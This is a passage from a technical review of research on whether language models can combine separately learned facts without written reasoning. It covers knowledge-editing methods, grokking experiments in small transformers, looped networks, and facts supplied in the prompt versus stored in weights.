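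The same-document result is weak evidence of composition, because the model can associate "Russ" directly with "Showing", the shortcut that invented facts were supposed to exclude. Remembering only which cities the document mentioned would also help, since each document has four couples and picking one of its cities at random gives the right answer a quarter of the time. The paper compares the model with random answers from the whole test set, which are right much less often.

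Mixing invented and real facts produced a cleaner success. Balesni and colleagues built 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that link invented people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They taught Llama 3 8B only these facts, then asked about properties of the real things, such as who created her favourite language. The model had learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document linked him to Hassan-Virtanen.

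The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the composed questions directly, and it gave the right answers much higher probabilities than shuffled ones. If it can only compose facts it knows, it could have answered at most about 65% of the questions, so it succeeded on a little under a third of those.

Some of those answers were guesses, though. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the test with 18 datasets and 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B got 8% right before it had learned anything about the invented people and 17% afterwards. After the usual correction for guessing, (17 − 8)/(100 − 8), the model composed about 10% of the answers. Qwen2.5-7B only went from 9% to 11%, which is hardly a success. An invented name can also hint at the answer, since Virtanen is a common Finnish surname and one of the datasets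 assigns people countries of birth. A surname can't hint at someone's favourite programming language, however, and Llama's improvement is too large to be noise.

### Does failure on taught facts mean failure on all facts?

The first version of the paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to compose facts silently. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The models learned the invented facts, since they recalled each one and used them in written reasoning.
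2. They couldn't combine those facts when answering directly.
3. A model that can't combine two facts taught this way can't combine any two facts that it learned from separate documents.
4. Therefore, models can't silently combine separately learned facts, and their successes on real questions must come from shortcuts or from facts that appeared together.

The experiment supports the first two statements well. The third is an assumption that fine-tuned facts are representative of all the facts a model knows, and the mixed case contradicts it. Llama 3 8B learned about Nadia and Scala from separate documents but sometimes combined the facts. Even a low success rate refutes the conclusion that this never happens.

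The results still support a narrower claim, that these four models couldn't combine two facts when they had learned both through fine-tuning. The revised paper draws roughly this conclusion but doesn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

One guess by Balesni and colleagues is that the bridge entity has to play two roles. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, but looking up Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, and the vector that works for one role may not work for the other. A real entity like Scala appears in both roles in thousands of documents, whereas each invented spouse appeared in only two single facts and at most one composed question. Zhang and colleagues, who trained small networks from scratch, likewise found that composition fails when the second fact has never appeared in a composed example.

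### When one fact changes, do the others follow?

Knowledge editing offers another test. If one fact is edited, such as a person's citizenship, a model that combines facts should also change its answers to questions that depend on it, such as who leads that person's country. The edited fact is as artificial as an invented one, but the rest of the chain is real, so the test closely resembles the mixed case.

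*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced the standard questions for testing whether an edited model can combine its new facts. On a set of real-world changes, nearly every editing method got GPT-J (2021) to recall the new facts almost perfectly, but its answers to questions that combine facts got much worse. Written reasoning improved those answers a lot. Making many edits at once, up to 3,000 in one test, made the answers worse still.

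Models now combine newly taught facts better than they used to, but their success depends heavily on how researchers teach the facts. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, worked mainly with Qwen3-32B (2025). They wrote each new fact into a short background story and had the model write questions that required combining it with other facts. A copy of the model that could see the story answered these questions, and the model learned to imitate those answers without seeing the story. They compared this method with simpler ones on realistic changes, such as a company's new chief executive, and on implausible ones, such as Japan's official language becoming Swedish.

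| Composed questions Qwen3-32B answered correctly | Realistic, direct | Realistic, written reasoning | Implausible, direct | Implausible, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights | 4.3% | 3.6% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the fact | 86.5% | 83.5% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Imitating answers to questions about the fact | 88.7% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
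| Imitating answers to composed questions | 93.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 43.6% |

When the model answered directly, it recalled at least 96% of the edited facts in their original wording, whichever of these methods had taught them. With written reasoning, its recall of facts taught with AlphaEdit fell to 17.5% for realistic facts and 35.5% for implausible ones, and its recall of implausible facts fell to 72–76% for the two methods based on imitating answers. The practice questions raised the model's score on implausible facts from 36% to 89% when it answered directly.

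Written reasoning then halved that score. When Qwen wrote out its steps, it sometimes recalled the new fact, labelled it as fictional and reverted to the original fact. Gao and colleagues raised the score to 83% by training the model to imitate the reasoning as well as the answers. Written steps therefore help with edited facts only if the model treats those facts as true while it is writing.

The scores on realistic changes are probably less impressive than they look, because the answer is often the edited fact itself. If an edit gives a country a new president, the answer to "Who is the president of the country where this author was born?" is the new president's name, which training has just taught the model to say. To answer "Where was the president of this country born?", the model has to use the new name to find another fact. Shi found that 241 of the 300 two-hop MQuAKE questions used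 to test Qwen2.5-7B were of the first kind, and that the three main models tested answered 81–89% of such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. The score fell to 30% when the new fact was only an intermediate step.

*CaKE* (2025), a method that trains on two-hop practice questions, also looks weaker under this split. Its worked example changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, then asks for the capital of his country, which the edited model should give as "London". *CaKE* reports improvements at several chain lengths and wherever the edited fact falls in the question. But on 213 questions where the edited fact served only as a bridge, Shi found that it scored 27–34%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

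The choice of score also matters. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that its editing method beats the strongest competing method on Llama 3 8B by a relative 6.3% on two-hop questions and 15.8% on four-hop questions. The paper's score counts an answer as a success if the edited model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model can pass even if it would generate an answer that is neither of the two.

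### A word to say and an entity to read

Shi's explanation for the 30% is that fine-tuning teaches a model to say the new fact without changing the information used in the second lookup. For example, one edit made the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia", because it had learned to produce that word whenever her citizenship came up. The *CaKE* version answered "Russian", which was correct before the edit.

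To find out what input the second lookup received, Shi compared the vector at the end of "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" with the vectors the original model forms from text about Latvia and about the old country. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, the vector was closer to the new entity's vector than to the old one's in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning.

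In a patching experiment, Shi replaced the vector for the bridge entity with the one the original model forms when it reads the new entity's name, and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and the other edited versions of that model. With the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one, accuracy was 20% or lower. The second lookup still worked in many cases, so the problem was mostly in the vector for the bridge entity.

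Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the right vector into the model:

loss = L(text) + 3 × (L(read) + L(keep))

L(read) is the squared distance between the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" and a target vector, scaled by the size of the target. The target is the original model's vector for "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia". L(keep) penalises changes to the same kind of vector for three other people, so that the model doesn't treat them as Latvian too. Training uses no composed questions.

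| Share right when the new fact is only a bridge | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | Llama 3 8B (2024) | Qwen3-8B (2025) | Qwen2.5-14B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | 61% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| *CaKE* | 27% | 34% | 31% | 42% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | Not tested |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 78% |

On questions mixing invented and real facts, LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 17% to 49% for Llama 3 8B and from 11% to 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models could answer about two thirds of these questions when the real thing was named directly, so they could not be expected to score higher than that. The repairs that Balesni and colleagues had tried reached at most 22% when applied at the same layer. Pulling the vector towards the word to be said or towards the input word, with everything else held equal, also failed on the edited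 facts, so success seems to depend on the choice of target.

In the table, a model edited with AlphaEdit does about as well as the unedited model, because AlphaEdit writes the new fact into low layers, where the second lookup can use it. But when the edited fact was needed for the second lookup, the edited model answered only 2–12% of questions. This fits the idea that the model can't use a fact stored in a low layer once the bridge entity has formed in a higher one, though Shi's explanation is that AlphaEdit ties each edit to a subject named in the prompt.

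Shi presents these results as lifting the two-hop curse, but they do so only in the mixed case. The paper doesn't test pairs in which both facts are invented, where models had scored at chance. LEGIBLE would also struggle there, because it needs the model to already have a good representation of the bridge entity, and a model has none to copy for an invented spouse called Hay.

The scoring is also lenient, accepting the right answer anywhere in the output and in either of two phrasings. Under a stricter score, LEGIBLE fell from 71% to 50% on Qwen2.5-7B, but the unedited model fell from 54% to 35%, so the advantage held. After editing with LEGIBLE, the 7- and 8-billion-weight models kept between 46% and 66% of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 93–99% with AlphaEdit. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the results come from a single-author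 preprint.

Shi also applied the method to facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, such as someone's real citizenship. Rewriting these facts added no information, yet accuracy on new questions that required combining facts the model knew rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Rewriting 120 facts of one relation barely changed the model's accuracy at combining its other facts (54% before, 56% after). At least in this model, part of the compositionality gap seems to come from how the network stored each individual fact, so a model that fails to combine one fact with others may still combine a related one.

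## Networks trained from scratch: what makes composition generalise

Researchers who study a finished model such as Qwen2.5-7B can't see which facts appeared in combination with others in its training data, so it is unclear whether this exposure is what makes a fact usable in a composed question. To find out, several groups have trained small networks from scratch on invented worlds. They write every fact and composed example themselves, so they know which answers a network could have memorised and which it must have worked out.

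### An invented world and four kinds of question

Wang and colleagues built an artificial world that several later studies also use. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 randomly chosen relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 facts. The entities are meaningless tokens, but with names added for illustration, two of the facts might be "Ada's teacher is Bo" and "Bo's home town is Carrow". Together they give the composed example "the home town of Ada's teacher is Carrow". They trained an eight-layer transformer on a mixture of single facts and composed examples.

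Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the facts out of the composed training examples. The network still learns these held-out facts individually. The composed examples use the other 95%, the practised facts.

The first and second facts in a composed question can each be practised or held out, so there are four kinds of test question. When both facts are practised, the question is still new to the network because the training data never paired those two facts. (The main experiment trained on 273,600 of the about 720,000 possible pairings of practised facts.) In the other three kinds, the first fact, the second fact or both are held out. A network that had learned a general method for combining facts would answer all four kinds.

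### Memorising first, composing much later

In a 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network got over 99% of its training examples right after about 14,000 training steps, but until then it had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of the new pairings of practised facts. They kept training it on the same examples, and after about 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of the new pairings correctly. Generalising long after memorising the training data is called grokking.

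Their explanation is that composing takes less storage than memorising. Suppose there are N practised facts and φ composed examples for each of them. A network that memorises everything has to store

N + φN entries

A network that composes stores each fact once in its lower layers, for use as a first hop, and again in its upper layers if the fact also serves as a second hop. That is at most

2N entries

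With N = 38,000 and φ = 7.2, memorising takes 311,600 entries and composing takes at most 76,000. Training quickly finds the memorised solution. But weight decay, a standard training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, slowly favours composing because it needs fewer entries.

The evidence fits this account well. Raising φ made the network generalise sooner, and with φ at 18 it answered 96.7% of new pairings correctly before it had finished memorising. Adding entities while keeping φ fixed did not have this effect. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking.

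Once the network had memorised its examples, the vector for the bridge entity was readable in layer 5, but changing it barely affected the answer until grokking. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) extended this experiment and could read the bridge entity from practised facts 92% of the time while their network was still only memorising.

Grokking never produced a fully general method. Wang and colleagues trained the network for two million steps, and its accuracy stayed at zero when both facts were held out of the composed examples. The storage argument explains this too, since training doesn't push the network to store a second copy of a fact in the upper layers if no composed example uses it there.

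A second world tested comparison questions. Each of 1,000 entities had values for 20 attributes, such as age, and the network had to determine which of two entities ranked higher on an attribute or whether they were equal. It again needed grokking, but this time it also succeeded with held-out facts. Its lower layers retrieved the two values in parallel, and its upper layers compared them. The network needed only one stored copy of each fact, so it could use facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training.

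### Which of the two facts needs practice

Wang and colleagues tested bridging only with both facts practised or both held out. Ye and colleagues added the two mixed cases and found that the network learned in three stages. It memorised the training data, then answered new pairings of practised facts, and much later answered questions where the first fact was held out and the second was practised. It never succeeded when the second fact was held out.

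To check that the second fact was the obstacle, the researchers took a few practised facts and removed every composed training example that used them as the second hop. The network still saw these facts as first hops and answered other questions normally, but it failed whenever one of them came second. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable sooner. For example, however much a network practises "the home town of Bo's neighbour", it doesn't learn from this to find Bo's own home town when the question identifies Bo only as "Ada's teacher".

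Ye and colleagues call the success with held-out first facts illusory. The network has the same vector after "Ada, teacher" whether the example stops there or continues with "home town", so single-fact training shapes the vector that a composed question uses as its bridge. When they removed the single-fact copies of the practised facts, the network could no longer use held-out first facts. It also failed when 50% or 30% of the facts were practised instead of 80%.

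"Illusory" seems too strong, because the network can't get the answer without the held-out fact. But the result does show that this ability depends on how the training data happened to be put together.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

Zhang and colleagues repeated the four-way test in 2026 with an eight-layer network and the same ratio of 7.2 composed examples per practised fact. Their network also succeeded only when the second fact was practised, even after 3.5 million training steps. They then asked why learning "Bo's home town is Carrow" on its own doesn't help when Bo is the bridge entity.

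They first checked whether the network represents Bo the same way in a composed question as in a single fact. They replaced the layer-5 vector for the bridge entity in a composed question with the vector for the same entity from an unrelated single fact, such as "Cy's brother is Bo". If the answer stays right, the two vectors are interchangeable. Early in training they weren't. Vectors from practised facts became interchangeable at about the time the network started to answer new pairings, and vectors from held-out facts did so later, as it learned to use held-out first facts. Replacing the vector with random noise made the answers wrong, so the network relied on it.

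The first hop therefore works even for held-out facts, so the failure must be in the second. When the network learns "Bo's home town is Carrow" as a single fact, its lower layers use "Bo" and "home town" to look up Carrow by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert the vector for Carrow into the word. In a composed question, the upper layers receive the vector for Bo instead and must look up his home town themselves, which single-fact training never trained them to do.

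Two tests support this explanation. If the upper layers only convert a finished answer, a single grid of weights W should be able to stand in for them:

h(final) ≈ W × h(layer 5)

This linear approximation was nearly perfect for single facts but much worse for composed questions at layer 5. The other test blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 barely affected single facts but cut accuracy on composed questions to almost zero. Blocking it in the lower layers harmed recall of single facts but barely affected composed questions.

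A retraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing still. They fed the vectors for held-out entities and relations into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to produce the right answers. They also continued the ordinary training so that the network wouldn't lose what it could already do. The network then did substantially better on questions with held-out second facts, although it had seen no composed example that used them. This required an extra training stage, 7,750 extra steps, and knowledge of where in the network the bridge forms.

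### Running the same layers twice

A looped network avoids the problem by passing each question through the same layers twice, so it can use the same stored facts both times. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving the bottom four layers and the top four the same weights. The shared weights also push the network to represent the bridge entity in the same form as an entity named in the text. The similarity between the two forms (where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction) was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the standard one.

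| First fact | Second fact | Standard network, invented facts | Looped network, invented facts | Looped network, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised, in a new pairing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Held out | Practised | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Held out | About 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Held out | Held out | About 0% | 84% | 66% |

The real facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and the network was trained from scratch on versions written in ordinary language. A looped network built like Llama scored a little lower on the real facts, and only 54% on invented ones when both facts were held out. Zhang and colleagues also report lower scores for their original looped network, about 80% when the first fact was held out and 60% when both were. Deeper looped networks did better, so depth may account for the difference.

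The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but the difference from the standard network is far too large to be due to chance. A network can learn to use a fact as a second hop without being trained on it in that position, if it can pass the bridge entity back through the layers that store the fact.

### A hundred thousand invented people

The short biographies that Karmim and colleagues wrote are closer to ordinary text. They cover 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. Only half of the people could appear in composed text, and nobody in one half had a friend or enemy in the other.

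The network failed the two-hop questions without composed text, so Karmim and colleagues added composed text to its initial training in nine mixtures. Some of this text left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and some named her ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). They also wrote both kinds as structured records. They then fine-tuned the network on questions about some of the people in the composed text and tested it on questions about the others.

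| Composed text added to the training | Two-hop questions, people in composed text | Two-hop questions, excluded people | Single facts, excluded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences that hide the bridge | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Records that hide the bridge | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Records that name the bridge | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 1% | 82% |

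Text that named the bridge didn't help by itself, probably because a network can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" as a single fact and so doesn't learn to work out who the friend is. Composed text also reduced the share of ordinary biographies, which is probably why the network recalled single facts about the excluded people less well. None of the mixtures helped with three-hop questions.

The 76% may not reflect composition. On questions where the network also got both separate facts right, its score falls to 60%. It must have done better on questions where it missed at least one of the facts, as you would expect if it were using a shortcut. The same drop occurs in all six mixtures that helped. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of the fine-tuning, but they don't report removing the matching composed facts from the initial training text, so the network may have just remembered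 where Marcus Halloway's friend was born. They suspect something similar, that composed text teaches associations about particular people and not a reusable method.

The failure on the excluded people is more solid. It is also expected from the earlier experiments on standard networks, since both facts in these questions are held out. Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that a network needs exposure to composed text before it can compose holds for standard networks trained in the usual way. But Zhang and colleagues' looped network and Venuto and Venuto's eight-layer network both composed facts without seeing composed examples of those facts in training.

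### When the network has to predict every token

Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both trained their networks to predict only the final answer of each example, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In "Ada's teacher's home town is Carrow", a language model also has to predict "home town" after "Ada's teacher's". No fact determines those words, because the sentence could mention anything about the teacher.

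Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether composition still works under this condition. Their world has two separate groups of 500 entities. The network learns single facts about both groups but sees composed sentences about only one. The test questions are about the other group, so neither fact needed for an answer has appeared in a composed sentence during training.

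A standard eight-layer network and a plain looped one almost never answered these questions correctly, however they were trained. The plain loop had only two composed sentences per practised fact, against 7.2 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which may explain why its failure seems to contradict their result. With four per fact and training on answers only, the plain loop learned all the new pairings of practised facts but still failed on held-out facts. Zhang and Chen cite other studies in which loops succeeded with about 6.8 and 12.6 composed sentences per fact.

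They also couldn't reproduce the success reported for DiscoLoop, a design that adds the network's first-pass prediction at each token to the second pass's input. In their 32 runs, the network computed the answers to its training examples on the first pass and copied them on the second, without using the bridge entity. Two runs that blocked this copying reached 97% and 100% accuracy on held-out facts.

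Zhang and Chen therefore designed their own looped networks, called Baton. Between the two passes, Baton converts its prediction of the bridge entity into the vector it would use if the name appeared in the text. One version, Baton-H, takes this prediction from the token just after "Ada's teacher". It got almost every held-out question right when trained only on answers, but none when trained on every token, because that training pushes the token's vector to predict "home town" instead of Bo. Removing this one target from training let accuracy reach 93% on average, though it later fell to 6%.

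Another version, Baton-Q0, computes the bridge entity in a separate set of vectors that have no prediction target of their own. It kept 99% accuracy when trained on answers only. When trained on every token, it reached 78% on average and then fell to 49%, with final scores from 14% to 86% across six runs.

To find out why, Zhang and Chen split the training signal for each token into three parts:

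q − y = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − y)

Here q is the network's probabilities for the next token, and y puts all the probability on the token that follows. p_train is how often each token follows in the training data, and p_ref is the probabilities a predictor would give if it knew the facts but treated all entities alike. After "Ada's teacher's", p_ref gives each of the teacher's ten relations a 10% chance. If the phrase appears only twice in the training data, followed by a different relation each time, p_train gives those two relations 50% each. The second part therefore trains the network to memorise chance patterns in the training data, and the third is noise from using one example at a time.

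They removed these parts by replacing the uncertain targets with probabilities:

| Training targets for Baton-Q0 | Highest accuracy, average | Final accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, as in ordinary training | 78% | 49% |
| Noise removed | 93% | 73% |
| Noise and accidental frequencies removed | 93% | 58% |
| Same, and no target for the relation after the bridge | 100% | 99% |
| Answers only | 99% | 99% |

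Noise explains some of the loss, but removing the reward for memorising didn't help any further. The target that matters most is the relation that follows the bridge's description ("home town" in the example). Adding that target alone to answer-only training lowered the final accuracy to 37%. It is only part of the cause in ordinary training, where removing it raised the final accuracy from 49% to just 61%.

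While accuracy was falling, the network still recalled every fact, and in nearly all runs it found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. When Zhang and Chen inserted the correct bridge entity, accuracy rose by no more than 18 percentage points, so the network was losing its ability to do the second lookup. They don't know how learning to predict the next relation damages that ability. The result is less clear with rotary position encoding, a way of telling the network where each token is that many current models use. With it, even answer-only training ended at 82% accuracy, against 35% for training on every token.

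### From small networks to large ones

Ordinary text probably contains too few composed examples of most facts for grokking. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum at about 5.4 composed examples per practised fact. They report that the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA supply about 0.5, which is why they chose an unusually dense part of Wikidata for their own test. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops.

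Popular facts may still appear as second hops often enough in training text for models to learn to use them that way. If ordinary text uses facts about countries as second hops more often than facts about years, that would help explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so much better on the country questions in SOCRATES. The need for such examples also fits the finding that Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented first fact with a real second one, but not two invented facts. Neither finding proves that large models work like the small ones, since nobody has counted how often the relevant facts appeared as second hops in their training text.

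The small networks also learn under very different conditions. Zhang and Chen's networks went through the same sentences 3,000 times, and Karmim and colleagues' networks saw their basic biographies several hundred times. The facts in the symbolic worlds are random, whereas real facts have patterns. A person's country, for example, is a good clue to their language. Such patterns could help a large model to compose, or give it more shortcuts. Model size seems less important, at least within the range of these experiments. Wang and colleagues found that bigger networks learned in fewer steps but failed on the same questions.

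The researchers are mostly cautious about this. Ye and colleagues call their findings preliminary guidance, because large models have much richer knowledge and probably combine it differently. Karmim and colleagues tested only two relations between people and one proportion of composed text per mixture, and they leave open whether related facts that appear close together in long documents could replace composed examples. Zhang and colleagues used a simple training method and repeated the layers only once. Zhang and Chen used a single sentence pattern and networks with a few million weights.

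If the reports that GPT-6 Astra loops are correct, the results from looped networks suggest one reason it got better at answering composed questions without written reasoning. But the plain loop sometimes failed, so looping alone isn't always enough.

An open model such as OLMo would allow a more direct test, because its training text is public. Researchers could count how often each fact appears after a description of an entity rather than after its name, then check whether the count predicts which facts the model can use as a second hop.

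## Facts in the prompt compared with facts in the weights

The standard networks trained from scratch could use a stored fact as a second hop only after practising it in that position. A fact stated in the prompt needs no such practice, because the model can find it by reading. How much the model must recall in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" depends on what the prompt says first:

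| Stated before the question | Hop the model can match in the text | Hop it must recall from its weights |
|---|---|---|
| "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula." | Both | Neither |
| "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder." | The singer | His mother |
| "Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula." | His mother | The singer |
| Nothing | Neither | Both, in order |

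Only the last case requires a stored fact about someone not named in the prompt. When the prompt names Stevie Wonder as the singer, the bottom layers can start recalling facts about him as soon as they process his name. When the prompt gives only his mother, the model has to recall only who sings the song, and attention can match that result to the sentence about Lula. The two mixed cases are harder than the first, even for models that can write out their reasoning. If a shortage of layers were the only difficulty, they should be almost as easy.

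### How attention follows a chain in the text

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on a simplified two-hop task with the facts in the prompt. Each example contained five two-hop chains, shuffled together, followed by the head entity of one chain. The network had to name the entity at the end of that chain. The entities were symbols whose links changed with every example, so storing the links in the weights would not have helped.

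The trained network answered every question correctly, and skipping its feedforward parts barely changed this. Attention did all the work, one step per layer. With the "Superstition" facts in place of symbols, the steps are:

1. In layer 1, each entity at the end of a fact copies the entity at its start. The vector for "Stevie Wonder" now also records "Superstition", and the vector for "Lula" records "Stevie Wonder".
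2. In layer 2, the last token, which asks about "Superstition", attends to the vector that records "Superstition" and copies the name it finds there, Stevie Wonder.
3. In layer 3, the last token attends to the vector that records "Stevie Wonder" and copies out "Lula".

A chain of k hops takes k + 1 layers this way. In theory, another method needs a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of k, but the network didn't learn it.

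Facts stated in the prompt are easier to combine than stored facts because attention in any layer can read the prompt. The model can therefore use a stated fact at whichever layer it identifies the bridge entity, but it can retrieve a stored fact only in the layers whose weights hold it.

The network learned the method abruptly. For about 400 training steps it picked the end of a chain at random, and at around 800 steps its accuracy jumped. Guo and colleagues reproduced the jump in a model with just three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, which set how strongly each layer attends to the right token. The share of attention that reaches this token is

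w = e^u / (e^u + M)

where M stands for the competing tokens and u is α in layer 1, β × w1 in layer 2 and γ × w1 × w2 in layer 3. While w1 and w2 are close to zero, a larger γ gains almost nothing. The steps are useful only together, so progress is invisible until all three start to work.

### Lookup tables for Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026, Greenblatt also tested a large model with the facts in its prompt, using real questions. For every hop, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) a table of all the possible entries, such as a list of physics Nobel winners that begins "1901: Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". He tried putting the tables before and after the question, and he tried repeating everything. With repeats, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. From memory, it answered fewer than a third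 of the two-hop questions correctly.

Since this is only string matching, as he cautions, the score doesn't show how well the model would combine facts scattered through ordinary prose.

The drop in accuracy at four hops looks more like a limit on how long a chain the model can follow than a build-up of random errors. If each hop had an independent 7% chance of failing, the model would get about 75% of four-hop questions right, but it would also get only about 80% of three-hop questions right. It answered every three-hop question correctly.

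Below that limit, Opus 4.5 can take the hops in order when the tables supply the facts. A composed question without tables also requires it to retrieve a stored fact about an entity it has only just worked out. It can retrieve the facts when the question names the starting point, as its near-perfect score on single lookups showed. So nearly all of its failures at two and three hops come from having to retrieve facts from the weights midway through the question.

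The tables don't show why that is hard. The second fact may be stored in layers that the network has already passed. Or each recall may take several layers, while matching text in the prompt takes one or two, so the network runs out of layers.

Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine the invented facts when the facts were in the prompt, but not after learning them by fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) also found that models generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information learned by fine-tuning, with some exceptions.

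Some of this difference may come from imperfect storage. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that converts whole documents into feedforward weights. Even with exactly the right documents, models did worse on multi-hop questions with these weights alone than with the text in the prompt. The paper attributes this gap to details lost in the conversion. Using both the weights and the text worked better than using the text alone.

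### Finding the right facts among the wrong ones

Models have a different difficulty when the prompt states the needed facts alongside others. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B (2023) short texts that put a species in a genus and that genus in a family, all with invented names, and asked for the species' family. The model could answer when the prompt contained a single chain. When they added a second chain about another species, the probability of the right answer halved, and the model gave the wrong family about as much probability as the right one.

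The three-layer network did the same early in its training. It had learned to tell the end of a chain from a bridge, because a bridge appears in two facts, but it couldn't yet tell which end belonged to the question. Llama 2 got past this stage after fine-tuning on only 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, and then gave the right answer a high probability even with four distracting chains. Opus 4.5 coped with the many irrelevant entries in Greenblatt's tables, so newer models have probably learned to handle irrelevant facts from their ordinary training.

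Real documents are harder to search. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) tested open models on MuSiQue, giving them up to 20 passages with each question.

| Accuracy on MuSiQue with passages supplied | Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| With written reasoning | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuned on similar questions | 58.1% | 63.5% |
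| Fine-tuned, with passages that can attend to later ones | 63.0% | 65.5% |

The models got most questions wrong even though the prompt contained every fact they needed. Written reasoning raised accuracy by only about eight points, so the lack of room for silent steps can't be the main problem. Accuracy also fell as the relevant passages moved further apart. When Huang and colleagues removed the passage for the first hop, accuracy stayed fairly high, so some of the right answers didn't depend on following the chain.

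The last row of the table concerns reading order. If the second fact comes before the first, the model processes it without the information that makes it relevant, because tokens can't normally attend to later ones. Letting the passages attend in both directions removes this limitation. Putting the passages in the order of the chain also raised the fine-tuned Qwen's score by 1.4 points, and reversing them lowered it by 2.4. Reading order may partly explain why repetition helped Opus 4.5, since the model reads the second copy of each table after the whole first copy.

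Older results show how much distractors alone lower accuracy. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, tested GPT-3.5 (2022) on 100 HotpotQA questions with written reasoning. The model got 83% right when given only the passages it needed, 74% when half the passages were distractors, and 73% when four fifths were. Without any passages, it got 40% right.

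### One fact stated, one recalled

In the mixed case, the model has to combine a fact in the prompt with one stored in its weights. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, first asked six models for single facts and kept the ones each model could recall. They then added a new fact to the prompt that connected to the stored one. For example, a model that can recall that the earth is spherical is given the fact that Z-man was born on earth, and has to give the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option, and the models could write out their reasoning.

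On questions about biology, they often chose "unknown" although they had everything they needed:

| Share of "unknown" answers | No facts stated | One fact stated | One fact stated, with a warning that it isn't enough | Both facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 24% | 63% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 18% | 59% | 34% | 13% |

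Every model here except o1-preview answered "unknown" more often when given a useful fact than when given none. The instructions in both middle columns asked the models to use their own knowledge, but they did so more often only when given an explicit warning. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without the added fact and incorrectly with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options, and even described the information as insufficient.

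Because the models could reason in writing, a lack of depth doesn't explain this. Cheng and colleagues suspect the cause is the training that turns a model into an assistant, where a question comes either with a text that answers it or with no text, and rarely with a text that contains only half of what is needed. This explanation is plausible but untested.

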